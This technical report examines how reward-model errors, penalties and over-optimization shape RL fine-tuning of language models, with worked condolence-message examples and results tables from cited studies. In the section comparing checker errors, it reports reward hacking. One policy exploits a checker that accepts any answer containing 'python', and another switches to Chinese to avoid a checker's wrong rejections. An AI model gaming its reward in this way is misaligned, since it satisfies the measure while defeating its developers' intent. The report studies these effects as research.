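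The same rule would harm creative writing. Suppose a strange, intimate elegy has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while a conventional one has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting half the standard deviation leaves the strange elegy with 0 and the conventional one with 0.8, so training would push the policy towards conventional, inoffensive poems.

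## Which reward-model errors turn into wrong penalties

A reward model causes a wrong penalty when it scores a good condolence message below the baseline, because training then makes the policy less likely to write that message. If it scores a bad message above the baseline, the penalty is missing, and training makes the message more likely instead of less.

In group-relative training, an error in one message's score also changes the advantages of the others, because they all share one mean. Suppose the spread-out scores from the earlier example (2.0, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.9) are exactly right. The table shows the GRPO advantages for those scores and for two cases in which the reward model scores one message incorrectly.

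| True score | No error | Best message scored 0.5 | Worst message scored 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.27 | −1.39 | −0.04 |
| 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.06 | −0.72 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.83 | −0.89 |
| 0.9 | −1.52 | −0.50 | 1.64 |

Underrating the best message also removes two-thirds of the worst message's penalty. Overrating the worst message removes its penalty and wrongly penalizes the other three.

Developers usually compare reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. This average doesn't show where in the ranking the errors are. For example, 100 messages form 4,950 pairs. A reward model that reverses only the order of the worst 50 gets 1,225 pairs wrong, and so does one that reverses only the best 50. Both are about 75 per cent accurate, but they can lead to very different policies.

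### Over-optimization

The best-known consequence of reward-model errors is over-optimization, in which the policy's measured reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first released in 2022. To avoid paying for human judgements at every step, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the resulting policies with the gold model.

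The gold reward rose at first and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting model. KL divergence measures how much one model's probabilities differ from another's. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

gain = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at e^(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far from the start. Larger proxy models changed the constants smoothly, while larger policies over-optimized about as much as small ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also reports that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score there. In that set-up, then, the penalty did no more for true quality than stopping earlier would have done.

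This pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. It is less clear how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied dataset size but did not derive a law for it.

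One possible remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 million and 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each round, they sampled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, labelled them with the gold model, and retrained the proxy and then the policy.

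Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but most variants gained little after the third, and every design still showed a small amount after the fourth. Pooling the preference pairs from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, such as training on only the latest pairs. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was more robust than other initializations, which often failed to recover from early over-optimization. The experiments used very small models and simulated annotators, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the gains.

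Wolf and colleagues note that reward models tend to be poorly calibrated at high scores, which earlier researchers attributed to a lack of data in that range. New rounds supply some of that data.

### Errors among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about why high scores matter so much for the policy that exactly maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the proxy's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the policy moves further from the starting model.

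The theorem makes two assumptions. For each prompt, the true rewards of the starting model's responses are uniform between 0 and 1, so a reward of 0.9 means that a response is better than 90 per cent of what the model writes. And the proxy only reorders responses: it hands out the same set of scores, but possibly to the wrong ones. The expected true reward of the final policy is then

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

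where u is a proxy score and f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the response that received it. The KL divergence depends only on β, not on the order.

The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of a top-scoring response by a factor about 22,000 times as large as the factor for a bottom-scoring one. The lower-scoring half of the responses ends up with 0.7 per cent of the probability, so the order within that half hardly matters. The table gives the formula's results for three values of β, with a starting model whose average score is 0.5.

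| How the proxy orders responses | Pairs ranked correctly | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 100% | 0.582 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Worst half reversed | 75% | 0.566 | 0.898 | 0.980 |
| Best half reversed | 75% | 0.556 | 0.595 | 0.520 |
| All but the best tenth reversed | 19% | 0.469 | 0.642 | 0.974 |
| *KL divergence from the start* | | *0.04* | *1.30* | *2.91* |

At β = 0.1, reversing the order of the best half of responses removes 76 per cent of the possible improvement, while reversing the worst half removes about half of one per cent, even though both proxies have the same pairwise accuracy. At β = 1, where the policy barely changes, the two reversals do similar harm. How much the order of the best responses matters therefore depends on how hard the developer optimizes.

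The last proxy misranks four pairs in five, yet at β = 0.02 it produces a nearly perfect policy. *Chasing the Tail* concludes that correctly ranking a small top fraction, such as the top tenth, is enough at moderate KL. The table gives some reason for caution about "moderate", since the same proxy reaches only 0.642 at a KL divergence of 1.30.

The second assumption also excludes some common faults. Under it, the proxy's score depends only on true quality, so two equally good condolence messages always get the same score. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a reward model that favours clichés or long messages. It also doesn't cover one that gives all the best messages nearly the same score, because the proxy must use the full range of scores.

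The paper's training experiments test the broader idea with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences between two responses. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from several strong models. GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics, and GRPO trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the scores. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Accuracy is agreement with GPT-4.1 on pairs written by Qwen3-8B (high reward) or by the base model (low reward).

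| Rubric refined with | High-reward accuracy (%) | Low-reward accuracy (%) | Wins, general prompts (%) | Wins, health prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 21.7 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 33.5 | 22.4 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. The rubric refined with a great pair was less accurate on weak responses but more accurate on strong ones, and it trained the better policy. In the last two rows, however, the diverse pairs slightly lowered accuracy on strong responses and still improved the policy. The paper counts ties as errors, and rubrics often give two good responses the same total, so accuracies below 50 per cent do not mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing.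 Some of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties.

In longer runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained with rubrics refined iteratively on diverse pairs declined much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, so that the same preferences would apply in both roles. The win rates therefore measure how well the policies matched GPT-4.1's preferences, though scores on two professional benchmarks with expert-written criteria also rose overall.

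### From the final policy to the penalties

The theorem describes the policy at the end of training, and *Chasing the Tail* does not count the penalties given during training. Any conclusion about those penalties is therefore an inference from the theorem rather than a result the paper reports.

At the start of training, the average proxy score is 0.5. Reversing the order of responses within the worst half or within the best half moves none of them across that average. Neither proxy therefore causes any wrong penalties at the first step, measured against the policy's true average, although the sizes of the updates are wrong.

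The average score rises as training continues. If the proxy has reversed the best half, the best response scores just above 0.5, so it is among the first good responses to fall below the average. With β = 0.1, the average ends up at 0.9, and by then every response with a true reward above 0.6 scores below average and gets a negative advantage. A proxy that has reversed the worst half never causes this error, because the responses it misranks all stay below the rising average and correctly get negative advantages.

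Even with a perfect reward model, penalties later in training fall on good responses. At the β = 0.1 solution, 37 per cent of the policy's responses score below its average, and 98 per cent of those would have been in the better half of the starting model's output. Penalizing them is correct if they really are worse than what the policy now usually writes. To determine this, the reward model has to distinguish between good responses, such as competent and excellent condolence messages, and the rubrics in the experiments were least accurate at ranking good responses.

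### Wrong penalties that do no harm

Some wrong penalties may help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies which responses gain probability during training in a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy. If responses have nothing in common, training pushes each one by its probability times its advantage. A common response can therefore gain probability much faster than a better but rarer one.

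Suppose the policy writes a bland but acceptable condolence message 30 per cent of the time, an excellent one 1 per cent of the time, and bad ones otherwise. The true rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1, so the average is −0.44. Each message gets a push equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the bland message and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one, about 26 times less. Shang and colleagues prove that in such cases the probability of the best response can fall until the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre one, and that escaping this state can take arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly scores the bland message −1, its push becomes slightly negative, and the excellent message becomes more likely from the start.

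They also identify errors that hardly matter. Giving the wrong score to a response the policy almost never writes has little effect. The size of an error also usually doesn't matter if the score is below the starting average, unless the response is among the best. But a bad response with a middling score can stall training even when the best response scores higher. In tests with Qwen3-1.7B on instructions with two checkable constraints, giving half credit for each constraint sometimes taught the policy only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that met both constraints taught both.

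The case that wrong penalties can help is weaker for condolences than the arithmetic suggests, because the simple rule assumes that responses share no features. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre response need not keep the policy from learning a better one if the two are similar. Most condolence messages have much in common, so learning to write a bland one may bring the policy closer to writing an excellent one.

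They used the theory to adjust pairwise accuracy. The adjusted measure counts a wrongly ranked pair as correct if the rejected response scores below the policy's average, because training will push that response down anyway. But the better response in such a pair scores even lower, so it gets a wrong penalty. The measure therefore misses some wrong penalties, while still counting errors in which a worse response would gain probability.

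To test it, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy. This suggests that missing penalties did more harm in these runs, but the evidence is weak because the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

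### Accurate but slow

A policy can also learn very little from a reward model that puts every response on the correct side of the baseline, if the scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread as reward variance, the variance of the scores of responses that the policy itself writes to a prompt. Pairwise accuracy does not measure it. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

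For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback prompts, again using ArmoRM to define true quality. They built five reward models, each trained on a different mix of pairs from the policy and the dataset. They also made an artificial reward model that ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between the scores. The table shows three of the five trained models and the two perfect rankers, ArmoRM and the artificial model, with all rewards on a common scale.

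| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on the dataset's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on the dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

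Training on the reward model that ranked responses perfectly but with small reward gaps raised true quality significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model raised true quality more than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to rank perfectly but produce slow improvement, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general.

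Accuracy mattered more later in training. In longer runs with the learned reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. Benchmark scores can also mislead. In the first table, the reward model trained only on the dataset's responses was the most accurate of the five on those responses but the least accurate on the policy's own, which are the ones that receive penalties.

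The main experiments used RLOO, which compares samples with one another but does not divide by the standard deviation of their rewards. GRPO does, and this would cancel a uniform shrinking of the reward gaps within a group. A policy trained with GRPO might therefore learn at normal speed from an accurate but flat reward model, but it would be subject to the sensitivity to noise described earlier. This too is an inference, because the test of the perfect but flat ranker used RLOO.

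### Comparing the two errors directly

The clearest comparisons of wrong and missing penalties come from mathematics and code, where an answer key makes both errors easy to define. A checker gives a wrong penalty when it rejects a correct answer (a false negative) and misses a penalty when it accepts a wrong one (a false positive). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors but largely leaves out reward models trained on human preferences.

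A useful summary of random errors is J, defined as 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, which equals the gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers. A checker that accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 60 per cent of correct ones has J = 0.3, and so does one with the two rates swapped. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) modelled the two rates separately on Python tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

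The difference is small, and dividing by the standard deviation could explain some of it. If 10 per cent of a policy's answers are correct, the first checker leaves an average gap of 0.89 standard deviations between correct and wrong answers, and the second only 0.62. If 90 per cent are correct, the two figures are reversed and false negatives become the more harmful error. A policy that already writes mostly acceptable condolence messages is closer to the 90 per cent case. By this arithmetic, random wrong penalties could do more damage there than random missing ones, the opposite of the Python result. No experiment cited here has tested that on open-ended tasks.

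Reward models rarely err at random. One that overrates a stock phrase, for example, will do so every time. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that training on code tolerated a moderate amount of noise, but it generated new random errors each time a prompt came up and, as the paper acknowledges, did not model persistent blind spots.

How much harm a persistent missing penalty does depends on whether the policy can learn to exploit it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming tests that always accept the same wrong programs. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems nearly unchanged, and the evidence suggested that training reinforced mistakes the policy was already making without teaching it to look for gaps in the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which accuracy fell from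 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy did not exploit a similar loophole that worked only half the time. Stock phrases in a condolence message are as easy to produce as the word "python", so a reward model that reliably overrates them has the more dangerous kind of fault.

Wrong penalties mostly remove useful signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) argues this about rule-based checkers that reject valid answers. In one mathematics study in the survey, repairing such rejections raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. But a policy can also learn to avoid a persistent wrong penalty. For example, when a checker rejected correct answers in English, the policy began to answer in Chinese.

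In open-ended tasks, this kind of avoidance makes the two errors hard to tell apart. The reward model from the earlier example wrongly penalizes plain messages by taking 0.03 off every message without a comforting cliché. A reward model that instead adds 0.03 to every message with a cliché overrates formulaic messages. The two models' scores differ only by a constant, so GRPO trains the policy to write clichés equally strongly with either one.

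## What lowering a response's probability does to the model

Penalizing a response, correctly or not, makes its tokens less likely. Probabilities sum to one, so other tokens must become more likely, and the penalty doesn't ensure that those tokens are better. Which tokens gain probability depends on how the policy computes it.

### One word in a condolence message

At each position in a message, the policy computes a number z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

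p(k) = e^z(k) / (sum of e^z(j) over all tokens j)

The logarithm of p(k) is therefore z(k) minus the logarithm of that sum. Its gradient is 1 − p(k) with respect to the logit of token k, and −p(j) with respect to the logit of every other token j. A penalty on token k moves the logits against this gradient. With a step size of 1, it lowers the logit of k by 1 − p(k) and raises the logit of every other token j by p(j).

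Suppose the policy has written "I was so" and gives "sorry" a probability of 0.6, "sad" 0.3 and "shocked" 0.1. A penalty on "shocked" changes the three logits by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. Multiplying each probability by e to the power of its change, then rescaling them to sum to one, gives 0.710, 0.263 and 0.026. "Sorry" gains more than "shocked" loses because the unpenalised "sad" also loses probability.

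Penalizing "sorry" instead makes the policy's choice more varied. The logits change by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, and the new probabilities are 0.438, 0.441 and 0.120, so both of the other words become more likely.

For small steps, an unpenalised token gains probability if its probability plus that of the penalised token is above the sum of the squared probabilities, which here is 0.46, and loses probability if the total is below it. "Sad" and "shocked" add up to only 0.4, so "sad" loses probability when "shocked" is penalised. "Sorry" exceeds 0.46 by itself, so penalising it raises the probability of every other word. The more the policy favours one token, the higher the sum of squares and the fewer tokens gain.

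### The squeezing effect

A penalty on an unlikely output moves probability to the outputs that are already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and Ren (2025) gives an intuitive explanation in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. A token's softmax probability falls if its own logit falls or if the sum in the denominator grows, and the quickest way to increase that sum is to raise the largest logit.

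Ren's analysis shows that the penalised token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the penalised token is less likely. The analysis assumes that only the model's final layer is trained, and it covers a single update.

In a whole response, the same calculation applies at every position, given the text before it. If the policy gave a word a probability of 0.99, the penalty lowers that word's logit by only 0.01, so ordinary grammar survives many penalties. The penalty lowers an unusual word's logit by nearly 1, and the policy's most probable continuation at that position becomes more probable. A rejected message from another writer may contain many unusual words, so training against many such messages can make the policy more likely to produce its own stock phrases,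 even though no annotator ever preferred them.

The change also spreads to other responses. According to Ren, how far it spreads depends on how strong the squeezing was, how similar the other response is, and how likely that response already was under the model. Ren and Sutherland use the effect to explain why long training with DPO on stored responses can make even the desired outputs less likely. This result is called likelihood displacement, and the next section covers it.

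In on-policy training, the policy samples its own responses, so "shocked" is penalised only when the policy writes it, which happens one time in ten. Most penalties fall on words to which the policy assigns fairly high probability, where the removed probability is more likely to spread. Long messages still contain some unlikely words, so on-policy training reduces squeezing but doesn't eliminate it.

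Pairing a penalty with an equal reward can cancel the squeezing effect. If training rewards "sad" and penalises "shocked" at the same position, the pushes on "sorry" cancel, and the probabilities become 0.413 for "sorry", 0.562 for "sad" and 0.025 for "shocked". GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so this cancellation also occurs at the first word of a message, where every response shares the same preceding text. Once the messages diverge, each word follows a different text, so no reward at the same position offsets the penalty. Ren notes that squeezing persists in DPO even though it should cancel according to the one-step calculation for paired updates, and looks for the cause in effects that build up over many steps.

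### Penalties have no end point

Training that raises a token's probability p has a natural limit, because log p cannot exceed zero and the size of its gradient with respect to the token's logit, 1 − p, shrinks as p approaches one. Training that lowers p has no such limit. Log p has no lower bound, and the gradient grows as the token becomes rarer, nearing its maximum size as p approaches zero.

Repeating the two penalties from the example shows the consequence.

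| Penalty | "Sorry" | "Sad" | "Shocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| On "shocked", once | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.026 |
| On "shocked", five times | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| On "sorry", once | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.120 |
| On "sorry", five times | 0.002 | 0.975 | 0.023 |

Five penalties on a word that the policy rarely used have nearly eliminated "sad", a good alternative. The penalties on "sorry" spread probability at first, but "sorry" soon becomes unlikely, and each further penalty then concentrates probability on "sad". Penalising the most likely word therefore helps only while it remains the most likely. A policy trained on its own samples would rarely write "sorry" after the first few penalties, so the penalties would mostly stop. Training on a stored dataset, however, penalises the same rejected message in every pass, even after the policy has become unlikely to write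 it.

Training methods limit the problem in several ways, but none prevents it completely. PPO and GRPO use clipping, which compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy sampled the batch. With the usual setting of 0.2, a penalty stops contributing to the gradient once the token's probability has fallen by more than 20 per cent. But clipping acts only after the probability has moved, so one large step can overshoot the limit. The comparison also restarts with every batch, so falls of 20 per cent in each of ten successive batches would reduce a probability by 89 per cent.

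A KL penalty does supply a target, which is the starting probabilities multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, as in the previous section. If "shocked" has a reward of −1, the other words have 0 and β is 1, the target probabilities are 0.640 for "sorry", 0.320 for "sad" and 0.039 for "shocked". "Sad" now gains in proportion to "sorry", so squeezing comes from the path of the gradient steps and not from the objective. However, a β of 0.001 would multiply the probability of "shocked" by e^−1000 before rescaling, so the penalty would do almost nothing to limit its fall. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used that value for the PPO and GRPO runs in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, and they dropped the KL penalty from their negative-only runs because the results were better without it.

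Developers can also give penalties a smaller weight. At a tenth of the step size, the penalty on "shocked" leaves probabilities of 0.614, 0.298 and 0.088. Probability moves in the same direction but more slowly, so rewards elsewhere in the batch have more influence over the result.

A weight that shrinks as the penalty takes effect addresses the lack of an end point more directly. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, use a loss whose weight is 1 when the policy and the reference model assign a rejected response the same probability. The weight falls towards zero as the policy makes the response less likely. At their setting, it halves when the response is 59,049 times less likely than under the reference model. For a response of 300 tokens, that is an average fall in probability of about 3.6 per cent per token.

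DPO's updates shrink similarly once the policy separates the chosen response from the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, argues that these updates often shrink too little for "easy negatives", rejected responses on which the loss is already small. It attributes squeezing to the penalty on these responses, which remains too large and noisy.

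### One score for every sentence

GRPO gives every token in a message the same advantage, so a penalty for one tactless line applies to the whole message. If the line has 10 tokens and the message has 200, 95 per cent of the penalised tokens are outside that line.

The softmax formula also has the unhelpful effect of penalizing less probable words more. The penalty lowers the logit of a word with a probability of 0.95 by 0.05, but it lowers the logit of a word with a probability of 0.05 by 0.95, which is 19 times as much. The least expected wording is therefore penalized most, whether it is the tactless line or a precise memory of the person who died. A tactless remark in common phrases is penalized much less.

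With enough samples, much of this misplaced blame cancels out. Suppose a phrase that has no effect on the scores appears in four of the eight messages in a group. The average advantage of messages with the phrase is zero in the long run, but in a single group it is typically about 0.38 above or below zero by chance. Over 100 such prompts, the typical error falls to about 0.04. But the tactless line lowers the score every time it appears, so its penalties accumulate.

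More samples don't help when a good feature regularly appears alongside a bad one. If the policy's messages with a line of prayer also tend to ramble, and the reward model scores rambling lower, training penalizes the prayer in batch after batch. The penalty is correct in a narrow sense, because messages with a prayer do score worse given how the policy continues them. A short message with a prayer would be better, but the policy may stop writing prayers before it learns to keep those messages short.

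An accurate critic, as in PPO, can identify more precisely which parts of a response were at fault. For mathematics, Ren describes a more targeted remedy that estimates how tokens influence one another to find the parts of a wrong answer that training should not penalise. It raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models. Such parts are easier to identify in mathematics than in a poor elegy with some good sentences, because a wrong solution often shares correct steps with a right one.

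### Training on penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained only on penalties can do surprisingly well despite these problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem and checking each automatically. One version learned only from its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and another only from its right answers, each with +1.

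The evaluation used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 reflects ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also depends on how many different approaches the model can still produce. AIME 2025 is a harder competition test.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
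| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of full weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, penalties alone raised single-try accuracy by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO or GRPO did, without lowering accuracy at 256 tries. Training on right answers alone lowered accuracy at 256 tries by 5.7 points. The AIME figures at 256 tries deserve less weight because the test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The paper's claim that penalties alone improve on the original model at every number of tries is slightly too strong, because the two are level on MATH at 128 and 256 tries.

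Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same softmax gradient that produces squeezing. A penalty raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the freed probability goes to alternatives that were already likely. They think this preserves variety, while Ren sees a danger of losing it. Both can be right, because training in these experiments penalises the model's own samples, which are often its most likely responses, and stops penalising a mistake once the model stops making it. On Zhu and colleagues' test set, the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, stayed close to its original level under negative-only training and dropped quickly under positive-only training.

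After hundreds of steps, performance declined noticeably under negative-only training. It did not decline in the version that also rewarded right answers at a tenth of the weight, so even a weak signal about where to move probability seems to have stabilised training.

### Why success rates matter

The contrast between positive-only and negative-only training is odd, because their exact gradients are the same. The paper defines positive-only training as maximising the probability of a right answer and negative-only training as minimising the probability of a wrong one. These probabilities sum to one, so the two objectives differ only by a constant. This is the baseline argument from the start of the report, applied to rewards of 1 and 0 for positive-only training and 0 and −1 for negative-only training.

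The different results must therefore come from practical details such as the small number of samples, several updates per batch, clipping, and the way each method averages over tokens and responses. Sampling noise probably matters a great deal. When all eight answers to a problem are right, negative-only training makes no update, while positive-only training raises the probability of all eight. On average this has no effect, but each batch favours the solutions that were sampled, and over many batches these can displace equally good ones. When all eight answers are wrong, positive-only training makes no update, and negative-only training makes eight updates that contain no information about which answer would have been right.

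By a rough calculation, negative-only training has (1 − s)/s times the noise of positive-only training, where s is the success rate and noise is the mean squared update for the same average progress. This assumes that individual updates from right and wrong answers are about equally large. The noise is one ninth as large at a success rate of 90 per cent, but about 66 times as large at 1.5 per cent.

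Experiments in *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fit this pattern fairly well. The researchers suspected that several surprising results in reinforcement learning held only where the model was already competent, and they tested negative-only training in mathematics and logic on a Qwen model and a Llama model. All versions of the training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 300 steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SynLogic consists of synthetic logic puzzles, and the KOR-Bench row covers that benchmark's logic section.

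| Model and test | Before training | Rewards and penalties | Penalties only | Rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

On puzzles that the models could hardly ever solve, they learned nothing from penalties alone, a good deal from rewards alone, and much more from both together. Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works where a model already has strong abilities in the domain. Their classification of models doesn't fit this conclusion perfectly, since they count Llama as weak in mathematics, yet penalties alone worked slightly better there than rewards alone. Llama was already solving about a third of those problems,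 so its success rate predicts the result better than the label "weak" does.

They also found that negative-only training kept entropy high on the logic tasks, where accuracy stayed poor. A policy's entropy can stay high just because it still produces many different wrong answers.

### Trusting only the rejections

Xu and colleagues give a different reason to learn from penalties alone, which is that a checker's rejections may be more reliable than its approvals. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes two tests may still fail others. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, no correct program written by Qwen3-4B failed the public tests, but 20.7 per cent of the programs that passed were wrong. On TACO, another set, 64.5 per cent of the programs that passed were wrong. Ordinary GRPO rewards these wrong programs along with the correct ones.

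Negative-only policy optimization (NOPO) penalises the rejected responses and never rewards the accepted ones. It weights the self-limiting loss described earlier by the share of responses in each group that passed. If all 16 sampled programs fail, the weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. If 12 pass, the penalties on the four failures have three-quarters of their full weight. The passing programs are evidence that the policy can move probability to better responses, but the loss doesn't push it towards any particular passing program.

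The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on CodeContests, scored on a fuller set of hidden tests. "Weighted" is Zhu and colleagues' method with rewards given a tenth of their full weight.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

With 512 tries, the NOPO model solved 160 of the 239 problems, compared with 122 for the original model. With one try, it barely improved on the original and was far behind GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, its single-try score was slightly below the original model's. Negative-only training therefore made the model more likely to produce a good program in many tries, but did little to improve its chances with one.

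These main experiments tested the models on the same problems used in training, although training never used the hidden tests. The results on other problems are therefore more persuasive. After training on CodeContests, the NOPO model averaged 29.5 per cent on three other programming sets with 16 tries per problem, compared with 23.7 per cent for the original model and 23.3 per cent for GRPO.

The group weight also seems to matter. Across five benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 52.1 per cent at 16 tries with the weight and 49.4 per cent with the self-limiting loss alone. Neither safeguard keeps training stable indefinitely. Xu and colleagues say that long training dominated by penalties can make entropy diverge, meaning the policy's choices become more and more scattered, so they evaluated the last version saved before this happened.

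### What a learned reward model can supply

All three studies used tasks with checkable answers, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly leave open how their method would perform on subjective tasks with graded rewards. Their results depend on conditions that a learned reward model only partly meets.

Tasks with and without a checkable answer differ most clearly in what counts as a negative example. A program that fails a test is wrong, regardless of the other programs in its group. With a learned reward model, the sign of a response's normalised reward depends on the rest of the batch, as Zhu and colleagues also note. If a method discarded the positive advantages from a group of excellent messages, it would only penalise the weaker ones, even though they are good.

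In mathematics, negative-only training stops updating the model on problems it has mastered. Group-relative penalties continue no matter how well the model writes, unless all the scores in a group are equal. Training with them therefore lacks the protection that helped Zhu and colleagues' model keep its variety.

A judge that rejects only definite failures would come closer to the conditions of these studies. Xu and colleagues tried something similar on olympiad mathematics by having a language model check its own solutions. They told it to reject a solution only for a specific error that changed the answer, and to accept it when in doubt. Its rejections were right 96 to 97 per cent of the time, but it caught only 9 to 13 per cent of the wrong solutions. With so few penalties to learn from, NOPO scored 0.9 points above GRPO at 16 tries with the smaller model and 0.5 points below it with the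 larger one.

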